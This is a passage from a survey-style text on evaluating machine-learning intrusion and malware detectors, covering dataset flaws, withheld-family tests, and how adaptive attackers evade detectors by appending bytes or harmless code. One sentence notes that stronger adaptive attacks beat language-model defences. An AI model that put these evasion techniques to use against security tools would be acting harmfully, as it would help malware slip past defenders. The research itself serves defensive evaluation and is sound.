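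Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, compared five versions of the dataset: the original, the corrections by Engelen's and Lanvin's groups, and two that they built with a different flow-recording program. They found that duplicates made up 3.6% to 6.1% of each day's packets. They also found a new oddity introduced by the repaired CICFlowMeter, which recorded some flows with over a hundred closing or reset packets. A random forest still scored highly on all five versions, and two other algorithms followed the same trend.

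Pekar and Jozsa describe this as robustness to bad data, while warning that high scores can hide flaws. Another explanation is that the test is easy enough to give high scores with or without the errors. All five versions come from the same five days of packets, with the same tools attacking the same machines, so correcting the errors leaves much of the repetition in place.

Another problem with the 2018 successor is that each attack in it took place within a short period. The original test of CADE, the method that looks for items far from every known class, used this dataset and included each flow's timestamp among the features. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without the timestamp, on both the original data and a corrected version. The table gives CADE's F1 for recognising an attack class absent from its training data.

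| Withheld attack | Original, with time | Original, without | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing remote-login passwords | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Overloading a web server | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In Flood and colleagues' results, CADE without the timestamp did badly on the original data but still recognised two of the three attacks almost perfectly on the corrected data. Their statement that performance was severely degraded in every version but the original therefore overstates the decline. The timestamp had partly made up for bad labels, so anyone who fixed only one of the two problems would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

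### Thirty papers and ten pitfalls

In a 2022 USENIX Security study, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls to find out how common such problems are. The papers came from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, which include USENIX Security.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the items the detector will meet |
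| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings or thresholds depend on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the method with simpler or existing ones |
| Inappropriate measures | The reported scores don't suit the application |
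| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the learning system itself |

Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. More than half had problems with their threat model or performance measures, or relied on a lab-only evaluation. The papers discussed only 22% of these pitfalls.

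Data snooping includes temporal bias, but it can also take much less obvious forms. For example, many text classifiers weight each word by how rare it is. If a researcher calculates those weights before splitting emails into training and test sets, information about the test emails leaks into training. Arp and colleagues also object to removing items with uncertain labels from a test set, because a deployed detector can't skip the hard cases. Joyce and colleagues removed such Windows files, and Kan and colleagues removed such Android apps, so their detectors might have scored lower on an unfiltered test set.

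Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers as representative examples of prominent work with machine learning, not at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. But the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear, and they invited the original authors to respond. The 49 who did, from 13 of the papers, agreed with 63% of the findings on average. Counting pitfalls doesn't measure how much each one inflated a score, so the study also includes four experiments, two of which are the Android and Kitsune tests.

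Another example is VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects security flaws in source code. In its dataset, some memory buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. A size of 32 appeared 116 times, 115 of them in safe code. The network seemed to rely on combinations of such details. A linear model that used only groups of three neighbouring pieces of code caught 96.3% of the flaws at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker.

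Flood and colleagues later reviewed 38 papers that used their seven network datasets, published between 2015 and 2023. They judged that 28 assumed the data contained no shortcuts and 33 assumed the labels were correct. Only a few showed any sign that someone had looked at the raw packets.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, summarises a 2022 seminar at which Apruzzese complained that reviewers are harder on datasets they don't know than on flawed ones they do. Four top security conferences had rejected one of his papers, each time partly because reviewers said it lacked details about its data, though these were in the appendix.

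In August 2026, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, still recommended Arp and colleagues' list to anyone designing an experiment. The list has lasted, but that doesn't show whether the papers have improved.

### Training in one place and testing in another

Checking features one at a time finds only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for. A more general approach is to train a detector on one network and test it on another, where the addresses, capture days and tools differ. Malware researchers can similarly train a detector on programs run in a sandbox, an isolated laboratory computer, and test it on behaviour recorded from real users' computers. If the detector relied on details specific to the first setting, its score should fall.

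If a detector scores lower on a second network, its original score does not carry over to that setting, but the drop doesn't establish that shortcuts caused it. The second network may have different attacks, busier harmless traffic, a different share of malicious items or less accurate labels. A threshold chosen on the first network may also be wrong for the second.

A connection's features also depend on the software that records it. Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial programs typically end a flow at the first closing or reset packet, whereas the repaired CICFlowMeter waits for both sides to close. The same attack can therefore produce different features on a company's network than in the dataset. Some malware also stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, and a sandbox usually has no real user opening files and visiting websites.

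An evaluator can separate some of these causes by also training a detector on the second network. Suppose a detector trained on network A catches 98% of attacks there but only 55% on network B, at the same false-positive rate. A detector trained and tested on separate data from B catches 80%. If the two training sets are similar in size and quality, about 18 points of the 43-point drop suggest that detection is harder on B. The other 25 points come from training on A instead of B, but this figure includes the effects of both shortcuts and real differences between the networks. The 80% could also depend on shortcuts specific to B.

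Removing a suspected shortcut and retraining shows more clearly how much a detector depends on it. Arp and colleagues did this with software that identifies programmers by their style. The programs came from a coding contest, where many contestants pasted the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never used. Removing the unused code from the test programs cut accuracy by 48%, which showed that the software had been using the templates as a shortcut. After retraining without that code, its accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original, so it could reach most of that accuracy without the shortcut.

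The two settings also have to be independent. The 2017 and 2018 Canadian datasets differ in size, with 14 machines in the first and some 500 in the second, but the same institute made both to a similar design, and Engelen and colleagues found the same flow-recording error in each. A detector that learned to recognise leftover packets in one could score well on the other by recognising them there too.

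## Does resistance to altered known attacks predict detection of new ones?

Cleaning a dataset doesn't add new attacks, so evaluators still need a stand-in for attacks that nobody has seen. Altered copies of known attacks are the easiest stand-in to produce, because software can generate any number of them. Some researchers present them as substitutes for zero-day attacks, which implies that a detector that resists altered attacks will also catch new kinds. Zaro originally planned to test detectors this way, and withheld some real attack families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones. But detectors that caught nearly every altered attack often missed families absent from their training data, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

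### One family out at a time

Zaro's check was a leave-one-attack-family-out test. With six attack families, it works as follows:

1. Divide the harmless items and each attack family into a training part and a test part.
2. Remove one family from the training data, and train a new detector on the harmless items and the other five families.
3. Set the alarm threshold on harmless items kept out of training, so that, for example, 1% of them exceed it.
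4. Measure the share of the removed family's test items that the detector flags.
5. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat until every family has had its turn.

This gives six detection rates, which the evaluator can average. All the data come from one network and one recording program, so a change in either can't explain a low rate, as it might when a detector moves to another network.

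A test on altered attacks leaves the training data alone and changes the test items. If x is a known attack's list of features and x′ is the altered version, then typically

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each feature i that the attacker can influence, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the rest.

The limit ε, often called the budget, keeps x′ close to x, whereas a new family can be anywhere.

Suppose a detector flags every connection that sends more than 2,000 packets per second, because the attacks in its training data sent about 10,000 and harmless machines rarely send more than 500. If an attacker halves the rate to 5,000, the detector still catches the attack. But it misses a password-guessing attack that sends three packets per second, a kind of attack absent from its training data. Resistance to alteration depends on how far the known attacks are from the decision boundary, and that distance doesn't determine whether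 a new family falls on the side the detector flags.

### Two tests of the same detectors

Zaro's study is a single-author preprint with public code and results. It uses a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, from which Zaro removed 384,774 duplicate or inconsistently labelled flows, leaving 1.7 million. Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, use decision trees. The random forest trains its 100 trees separately, while XGBoost trains its 300 in sequence, as LightGBM does. The other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. The 1D-CNN slides filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others.

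Every detector's threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. Zaro ran the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the split, the sampled flows and the starting state of each model. To alter the attacks, Zaro used several automated searches for changes that would lower a detector's score. The largest changes allowed roughly doubled a typical feature. The table gives the lowest detection rate any search produced, next to the average detection rate for withheld families.

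| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, altered (worst case) | Withheld families (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Using the altered-attack score to predict detection of new families would have overestimated it by 24 to 72 percentage points, and the gap appeared for every detector with every seed. Part of the gap arises because the altered-attack score pools all flows, most of which belong to two large families that are easy to detect. When Zaro weighted the withheld families by number of flows in the same way, the gap shrank to between 15 and 57 points.

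The size of the gap also depends on the budget. Zaro tried a looser budget that let a typical feature grow about fivefold. The tree detectors still caught about 99% of the altered attacks, but the FT-Transformer fell to 66.7% and the 1D-CNN to 18.7%, below its score on withheld families. Zaro treats this budget as a stress test because few real attackers could change their traffic so much. Still, a tester could make the 1D-CNN's two scores agree by picking an intermediate budget, and the agreement would only reflect that choice.

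A resistance score that is too high can still be useful if it ranks detectors correctly, but here the ranking was only roughly right. The tree detectors did better than the neural networks on both tests. However, the random forest and XGBoost were equally resistant to alteration, while the random forest detected almost twice as large a share of the withheld families. The FT-Transformer was more resistant than the other neural network but slightly worse on withheld families. The rank correlation between the two tests, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.60. With only four detectors, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in five.

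Zaro also tested the detectors on artificial attacks that were not close to any single original, made by blending the features of two flows from different families. The detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these blends, again far more than their averages for withheld families. A blend lies between two kinds of attack that the detector trained on, so it may still be in a region the detector treats as malicious.

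### Which families got through

The averages hide very large differences between families.

| Withheld family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading a server from one machine | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Overloading a server from many machines | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
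| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Training on single-machine attacks probably helped all four detectors catch many-machine ones, but the reverse wasn't true for the neural networks. When Zaro withheld the single-machine attacks from training and kept the many-machine ones, both networks missed about 96% of the single-machine attacks, so having a related family in the training data doesn't guarantee that a new family will be easy to detect. One possible reason is that single-machine attacks are more varied, with some resembling many-machine attacks and others unlike anything in that narrower family.

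Results also varied between seeds. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of withheld port scans in two runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three, so no run came close to its 48.1% average. The choice of flows in the training sample could determine whether the detector caught most of a new family or only about a quarter of it. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnet traffic or web attacks because their test sets are so small and the results so unstable.

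### Port scans, an AUROC of 0.949 and a 10% detection rate

Zaro reports that XGBoost detected only about 10% of withheld port scans, although its AUROC of 0.949 would look excellent on its own. That AUROC means that a randomly chosen port scan scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless flow about 95% of the time. To set off an alarm, a scan had to score higher than about 99% of harmless flows.

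Both numbers can be true if, for example, 10% of port scans score above every harmless flow and the other 90% score above 94% of harmless flows but below the top 6%. The AUROC is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.946. With a threshold that 1% of harmless flows exceed, the detector flags only the first 10% of scans. To catch the rest, the security team would have to accept a 6% false-positive rate. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that would mean 60,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000.

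A detector can have a slightly higher AUROC and still catch far fewer attacks. Averaged over the six withheld families, the AUROC was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, but at the chosen threshold the random forest caught 76.2% of the attacks and XGBoost caught 40.2%.

Detectors trained only on harmless traffic had the same problem. Zaro tested an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats items as unusual if a few splits separate them from the rest. Their average AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.88, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught only 4.6% and 10.5% of attacks. The isolation forest caught 61% of port scans, far more than XGBoost did, but none of the many-machine attacks that every supervised detector caught. A security team might therefore catch more attacks by running both kinds of detector, although it would also get false alarms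 from both.

The simple open-set method, which treats an uncertain "harmless" verdict as an alarm, lowered the random forest's average detection rate on withheld families from 76.2% to 67.0% but raised XGBoost's from 40.2% to 52.7%. Almost all of XGBoost's gain came from botnet traffic, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9% on a test set of 221 flows. Across the other five families, the average gain was about one percentage point.

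### Later traffic, a second dataset and impossible flows

A random split can inflate scores on known attacks, so Zaro repeated the experiment for three of the detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%. Scores fell on both tests, and the gaps stayed about as large, at 28.9 points for the random forest, 61.0 for XGBoost and 62.1 for the 1D-CNN. False-positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6% because the thresholds came from earlier traffic. Zaro split each family separately, so some training flows may be newer than some test flows from other families, which makes this a weaker test than the time-ordered split that TESSERACT requires.

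On the 2018 successor to the dataset, with three seeds, the gaps were 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the 1D-CNN. The direction of the result was the same, but scores for some attack families differed greatly. XGBoost caught 4.2% of withheld password guessing in the 2017 data and 100.0% in the 2018 data. A detector's score on a family in one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its score on that family elsewhere. The two datasets are so alike in design that the second is only a partly independent check.

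The altered attacks are also often unrealistic, because Zaro made them in feature space without keeping related features consistent. For example, a flow's bytes per second must equal its total bytes divided by its duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke such a rule, so no real connection could have produced them. Zaro then repeated the main searches, recalculating the dependent features after every change. The worst-case score rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN, fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer, and hardly changed for the trees.

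Flows that obey these rules may still be impossible to send. Zaro also suspects, but has not checked, that the tree detectors resisted alteration so well because they rely on features the simulated attacker could not change, such as the server's replies. A real attacker who found a way to influence those replies might evade the detectors more often, which would lower their scores on altered attacks without improving their detection of new families.

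### Why another test looked more encouraging

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues found much higher detection rates in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021), where they withheld each of the nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15 in turn. On average, a random forest caught 81% of the withheld class and a neural network caught 85.5%. The averages rose to 87% and 92% on a second version of the dataset, which describes the same recorded packets with different features. They concluded that such detectors can protect organisations against most new attacks to a significant extent.

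Fuzzers, which send a program random input to find input that breaks it, were the exception in the original version. The random forest caught 15% of withheld fuzzer flows and the neural network 20%. With the other set of features, those rates rose to 51% and 76%, but the random forest's detection of withheld exploits fell from 94% to 59%. How new an attack is to a detector therefore depends on the chosen features as well as on the attack itself.

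Sarhan and colleagues did not hold the false-positive rate constant, but it stayed below 1% throughout, so loose thresholds don't explain their high scores. The rate did vary with the attack class withheld from training, and the random forest flagged only 0.06% of harmless flows when that class was fuzzers, compared with about 0.36% for most other classes. It was raising fewer alarms of every kind, so it may have missed some fuzzers because its threshold was effectively stricter.

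To explain why some classes were harder to detect, Sarhan and colleagues measured how much each feature's distribution differed between the training data, which lacked one class, and the test data, which included it. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Most classes had an average distance of about 0.2 in the original data, and detectors usually caught them. Fuzzers had a distance of 0.5, which fits the idea that more distant classes are harder to detect, but exploits had the same distance and both detectors caught at least 90% of them. The "generic" class had the largest distance, 1.0. The neural network caught 96% of it and the random forest 59%.

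Distance therefore isn't enough to predict detection. A new attack can be far from all the training attacks and still fall on the malicious side of the detector's decision boundary. The measurement also depends on class size, because it compares whole datasets. A class with very few flows would barely change the overall distribution, however strange those flows were.

The flaws that Flood and colleagues found in UNSW-NB15, such as overlapping families and telltale time-to-live values, could also have made the withheld classes easier to detect. Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps, but time-to-live isn't on their list of removed features. A detector could have learned from eight classes that certain time-to-live values indicate an attack, then used those values to catch the withheld ninth.

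### Forty-seven detectors

Researchers have long known that supervised detectors, which train on labelled attacks, do worse on unseen ones. *Machine Learning Techniques for Intrusion Detection* (2013) describes an earlier comparison with that result. In *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?* (2023), Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 47 detectors and 11 datasets. They made 58 versions of the training data, each missing one category of attack, and measured the share of the missing category that each detector caught.

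Supervised detectors did well on known attacks but much worse on attack categories missing from training. Unsupervised detectors, which train without labels, did better on the missing categories but worse on known attacks, and they raised more false alarms. The best combinations of many copies of one unsupervised detector were only slightly worse than supervised detectors on known attacks and better on unknown ones.

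This seems to contradict Zaro, whose random forest caught far more withheld attacks than either detector trained only on harmless traffic. The main difference is probably the threshold, because Zoppi and colleagues did not hold every detector to the same false-positive rate. They chose each detector's settings by a correlation between its verdicts and the true classes, so one detector could catch more unknown attacks while raising more false alarms. Attacks also made up 79.7% of the flows in their version of CIC-IDS2017, so false alarms mattered much less than they would on a real network. Finally, their unsupervised detectors were trained on unlabelled mixtures of harmless traffic and attacks, while Zaro's were trained on harmless traffic alone.

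*Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) also favours unsupervised detectors for unknown attacks and supervised detectors for known ones. It compared 17 unsupervised algorithms on 11 datasets, and the best algorithm for each dataset scored above 0.8 on the same correlation in 6 cases. But the best algorithm differed between datasets, and a security team would have to choose one before seeing any results.

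### Attacks on processors

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a different kind of detector, designed to catch programs that exploit the inner workings of a processor. In the Spectre attacks, for example, the attacker tricks the processor into running instructions ahead of time and recovers secret data from the traces they leave. The detector computes a weighted sum of 145 counts of events inside the processor. Its training data included attacks and harmless programs produced by a generative adversarial network.

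Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues tested the detector on both altered and withheld attacks, all on a simulated processor. On 1.2 million samples from three tools that generate attack variants automatically, its AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.797 for an earlier detector called PerSpectron. For the withheld attacks, they used a version of k-fold cross-validation in which each fold leaves out every sample of one attack. The detector caught between 95% and 99% of the samples of several withheld attacks, including 98% for Medusa, of which PerSpectron caught 38%.

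Three other withheld attacks stole data before the detector reacted. After Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues added examples of these attacks to the training data, the detector recognised them with at least 99% accuracy. The processor counts therefore contained enough information to identify the attacks, but training on the other attacks had not taught the detector to use it. The detector's high score on altered attacks did not predict these three failures.

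EVAX's results suggest that training on artificial variants might help detectors catch new attacks, although a test on variants can't predict how much. EVAX's average error on withheld attacks was about a tenth of PerSpectron's, even when PerSpectron had also trained on output from an attack-generating tool. But EVAX used 145 event counts to PerSpectron's 106 and also trained on artificial harmless programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial attacks. Zaro did not test this kind of training and considers it one of the most useful things to study next.

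Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues also withheld individual attacks rather than whole families, so withholding one of their four versions of Spectre left three similar ones in the training data. Many of the newer attacks use an older technique to get the stolen data out, and a detector could catch a new attack by recognising only that step. The group therefore removed the step from the test samples. However, they did not reselect the 145 counts for each fold, so a withheld attack could still have influenced which counts the detector used.

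### What a withheld family leaves out

All these tests used historical attacks, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The results also depend on how the evaluator groups attacks into families. If Zaro had treated the two kinds of server overload as one family, the only family that all four detectors caught would have disappeared from the results.

Withheld families are also a doubtful substitute for attacks on undisclosed software flaws. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) examined 42 such incidents, compared them with two larger public databases, and concluded that the attackers' behaviour was usually familiar, even though the flaws were new. In the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, for example, attackers used an unknown flaw in a common piece of logging software to run their own code on other people's servers, which attackers had been doing by other means for decades.

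Jibunoh and colleagues call an attack a zero-day only if it involves an undisclosed flaw, which partly explains why every incident involved one. Their claim about familiar behaviour is more informative. It means that a withheld-family test may underestimate detection of new attacks if the intruder goes on to do things the detector has trained on, or overestimate it if the attack looks like normal traffic, as they say many do. They give Spectre as an example, but whether an attack looks normal depends on where the detector collects its data. EVAX detected Spectre attacks because it counted events inside the processor.

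The people who built the withheld attacks were also not trying to beat the detectors in these tests. Port scans in a 2017 recording came from standard tools, and nobody adjusted them to evade XGBoost. An attacker with a new method could study the detector and adapt. Zaro has one small measurement of this, because every attack is new to a detector trained only on harmless traffic. When Zaro altered the attacks to evade such detectors, using the looser budget, the isolation forest's detection rate fell from 10.5% to 0.5% and the autoencoder's from 4.6% to 2.9%.

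## How strong must the simulated attacker be?

To test how well a detector resists evasion, an evaluator has to simulate an attacker, and a weak attack makes the detector look robust. If a detector catches all 500 altered files, either it is robust or the evaluator searched badly for files that evade it, and the detection rate is the same in both cases. Researchers therefore ask for an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it targets.

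### How a defence passes a weak test

Attacks that follow gradients need a score that changes smoothly with the input. The score of a detector made of decision trees jumps at certain values and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. A neural network that rounds its inputs first has the same property. An attacker who finds the right direction by another method may still evade either detector easily.

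An attack can also stop too early or run with poor settings. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from image recognition. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the label a model returns, starts from an image of the class the attacker wants and moves it step by step towards the original picture. The attack counted as a success only if the altered image ended within 3 units of the original. The average distance was 3.42 units after 1,000 queries per picture and 0.41 after 5,000, by which point every attack had succeeded. Another attack, Guessing Smart, succeeded 5% of the time with its default settings. After a learning algorithm tuned those settings, it succeeded every time with the same number of queries.

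The third mistake is to ignore part of the defence. Suppose a defender strips unused code from each app before a model classifies it. An evaluator who attacks only the model may find that adding unused code works best, then see every attack fail against the complete defence. An attacker who knew about the stripping would add code that runs instead.

In image recognition, published defences repeatedly failed for such reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step without a usable gradient, the attackers computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step. Defenders then began to run adaptive attacks themselves, but *On Adaptive Attacks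 to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen more defences. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that evaluators have to tailor the attack to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, 2025) describes a similar pattern for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks got past defences originally reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

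This work produced some simple checks. If a result fails one of them, the attack is probably at fault:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single large step.
- An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with less.
- Random changes should not find evasions that a gradient search misses.
- Larger permitted changes should raise the success rate, and unlimited changes should raise it to 100%.

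Carlini and others also recommend running each attack until further steps stop helping, trying several kinds of attack, and aiming at the complete defence.

The last check on the list needs care when applied to malware. An attacker who can make unlimited changes can replace one image with another, but a modified malicious program must still do its harm. If the threat model only lets the attacker add to a program, some programs may stay detectable however much is added. An evaluator who finds such programs should look for the reason they stay detectable, ideally a proof, before crediting the detector.

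### The security evaluation curve

The detection rate under attack depends on how strong an attacker the evaluator simulates. A security evaluation curve therefore plots the detection rate over a range of attack strengths, with the false-positive rate held fixed. Strength can be the number of words changed, bytes added or queries made, and zero strength is the ordinary test with no attack. Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for their eight spam filters, but plotted the area under part of the ROC curve instead of the detection rate.

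Take two made-up malware detectors, both set to a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker may add pieces of harmless code to each malicious program.

| Pieces added | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A catches | 98% | 85% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Detector B catches | 94% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 45% |

The curves cross somewhere below five pieces. An evaluator who ran only the ordinary test would choose A, but against an attacker who adds ten pieces, B catches twice as much. If attackers add ten pieces to a fraction a of malicious programs, A catches 98(1 − a) + 40a percent and B catches 94(1 − a) + 80a percent. The two are equal at a = 4/44, so B catches more once attackers alter more than about one malicious program in eleven.

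Each point on the curve should come from the best attack the evaluator can find at that strength. An attacker who may add twenty pieces can always stop at ten, so the true curve never rises. If a measured curve rises, the search must have failed at the higher strength.

### What each kind of attack measures

A transfer attack is developed on a substitute detector and then tried on the target. It measures how much the target shares the substitute's weaknesses, so it may fail only because the two detectors are too different. A query-based attack uses the target's outputs to improve each attempt, and measures how much an attacker can learn from them within a query limit. A full-knowledge attack comes closest to the worst case if its search for evasive inputs is good.

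In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran five attacks on the same Android malware detectors. Each attack adds up to 100 slices of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. The blind attacker picks slices at random. The informed attacker also picks at random, but only among slices that change the detector's input features. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid query the detector during the attack, and EvadeDroid keeps a random slice only if it lowers the malware score. The full-knowledge attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, adds whichever slice lowers the score most.

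The table gives the share of previously detected malware that evaded detection, summarised over 30 months as an area under time. RAMDA is a neural network designed to resist such additions.

| Detector | Blind | Informed | AdvDroidZero | EvadeDroid | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 66.8% | 97.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LightGBM | 67.6% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
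| DeepDrebin | 49.5% | 76.8% | 30.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| RAMDA | 12.2% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 64.4% |

An evaluator who used only AdvDroidZero would conclude that DeepDrebin withstands about 70% of attacks, although the full-knowledge attack always defeats it. AdvDroidZero also did worse than informed guessing on three of the four detectors. An attacker who can query could guess instead, so its poor results must reflect a weak search rather than a strong defence. The blind attacker's results are worrying because that attacker needed only a verdict from the detector after each addition.

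These success rates may be somewhat too high, because Herzog and colleagues changed the detectors' inputs without rebuilding the apps. They used slices that earlier researchers had extracted from real apps, with a record of every feature each slice adds, and added those features to the inputs. A rebuilt app with 100 transplants might crash or look odd.

If the best attack found so far gets 30% of malware past a detector, the worst-case detection rate is at most 70%, and a stronger search could show that it is lower. A certified lower bound comes from counting the malicious files for which a formal guarantee, like Zaro's for network flows, proves that no change permitted by the threat model would evade detection. If the proof covers 45% of the malicious files, the worst-case detection rate under that threat model is between 45% and 70%.

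Smoothing can provide such proofs. The detector classifies many altered copies of a file and takes a vote, and if the majority is large enough, no small edit to the file can change the result. Herzog and colleagues note that for malware, these proofs cover edits to a file's raw bytes only up to a limited size.

### A Windows detector in three layers

Antivirus products usually combine several detectors, so a test of one model may not show how the product will perform. Vendors keep their designs secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open imitation called OBELISK from public descriptions. Its first layer compares each file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless Windows files. The second is a tree-based model that uses features of the file, much like the EMBER2024 detector. The third runs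 the program in an emulator (software that imitates Windows), and a neural network classifies its recorded behaviour.

Emulation takes about eight seconds per file, so the designer has to decide which files need it. In the standard version, the second layer can only block files as malicious, and the rest go to the emulator. The average file then takes at least four seconds. In the filtered versions, the second layer can also clear files. It treats a file as harmless if the estimated probability of malware is at most δ, and as malicious if the probability is at least 1 − δ. Only the files in between reach the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, each in three variants that gave the later layers different amounts of training data. Including the standard version, this made 37 systems.

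Without a simulated attacker, the most heavily filtered system still caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, even though its behaviour network trained on only 3,373 records instead of 67,611.

The four threat models differ only in what the attacker knows.

| Threat model | The attacker knows | How the attacker prepares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the system's parts | Attacks a public substitute model |
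| 2 | The signatures | Avoids the signatures and attacks the substitute |
| 3 | The second-layer model | Attacks that model, unaware of the signatures |
| 4 | The signatures and the second-layer model | Attacks both together |

All four attackers add either unused bytes at the end of a file or non-executable material from harmless programs, so the malware keeps working. They then test the altered files against the complete system. The researchers started with 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, and counted a file as evasive if any of its altered versions got past the system.

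Attacks transferred to the complete system more often when the attacker knew more. The standard version was the most robust under almost every threat model, and the variant in which both later layers were trained on filtered data was the least robust. Under attack, even that variant's best configuration detected somewhat less than the standard version, though the average drop was under 10%.

In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by people who didn't know them and about 25% of attacks by people who did. Material copied from harmless programs sometimes matched a signature, and the informed attackers left that material out. With the largest δ, an attacker could get the second layer to clear a file, so the emulator never ran it. In the most heavily filtered system, the behaviour network stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Attacks also slowed the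 systems down, because the altered files were larger and more of them needed emulation.

These results probably overstate the systems' robustness, and Ponte and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper limit. The test malware dates from April 2022, but the researchers collected the signatures in April 2025, so people may have written some of them after seeing that malware. The researchers also did not attack the third layer, because they lacked stable public tools for doing so. Changing unused bytes should not change what a program does, so the behaviour network was tested mostly on familiar behaviour, and it still contributed little.

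### Whole systems or isolated models?

Testing a layer in isolation can understate or overstate security, as Ponte and colleagues point out. Another layer might have blocked the attack, but a real attacker can also concentrate on the files that slip through every layer. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. Separate tests give the same results in both cases, so only a test of the whole system can tell them apart. Testing the whole system is also the only way to measure the slowdown.

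Isolated tests have practical advantages, however. A query-based attack on OBELISK with 500 queries for each of 700 files would take about 32 days if every query needed eight seconds of emulation, and repeating it for all 37 systems would take more than three years on one machine. The researchers therefore attacked the early layers and transferred the results. A score for one model also remains useful when a vendor rearranges the product around it, which would make a score for the whole system out of date.

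Secrecy is another reason to test the parts. OBELISK's signatures made the whole system look much safer until the attacker learned them. A vendor who tested only the whole system, against an attacker who didn't know the signatures, could mistake a weak model for a strong one.

An evaluator can combine the two by using the parts to build strong attacks and the complete system to score them. The evaluator could also run a small end-to-end attack, even on a slow system. At eight seconds a query, attacking twenty files with 500 queries each would take less than a day and might reveal a serious weakness that the transferred attacks missed.

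### A detector that additions cannot evade

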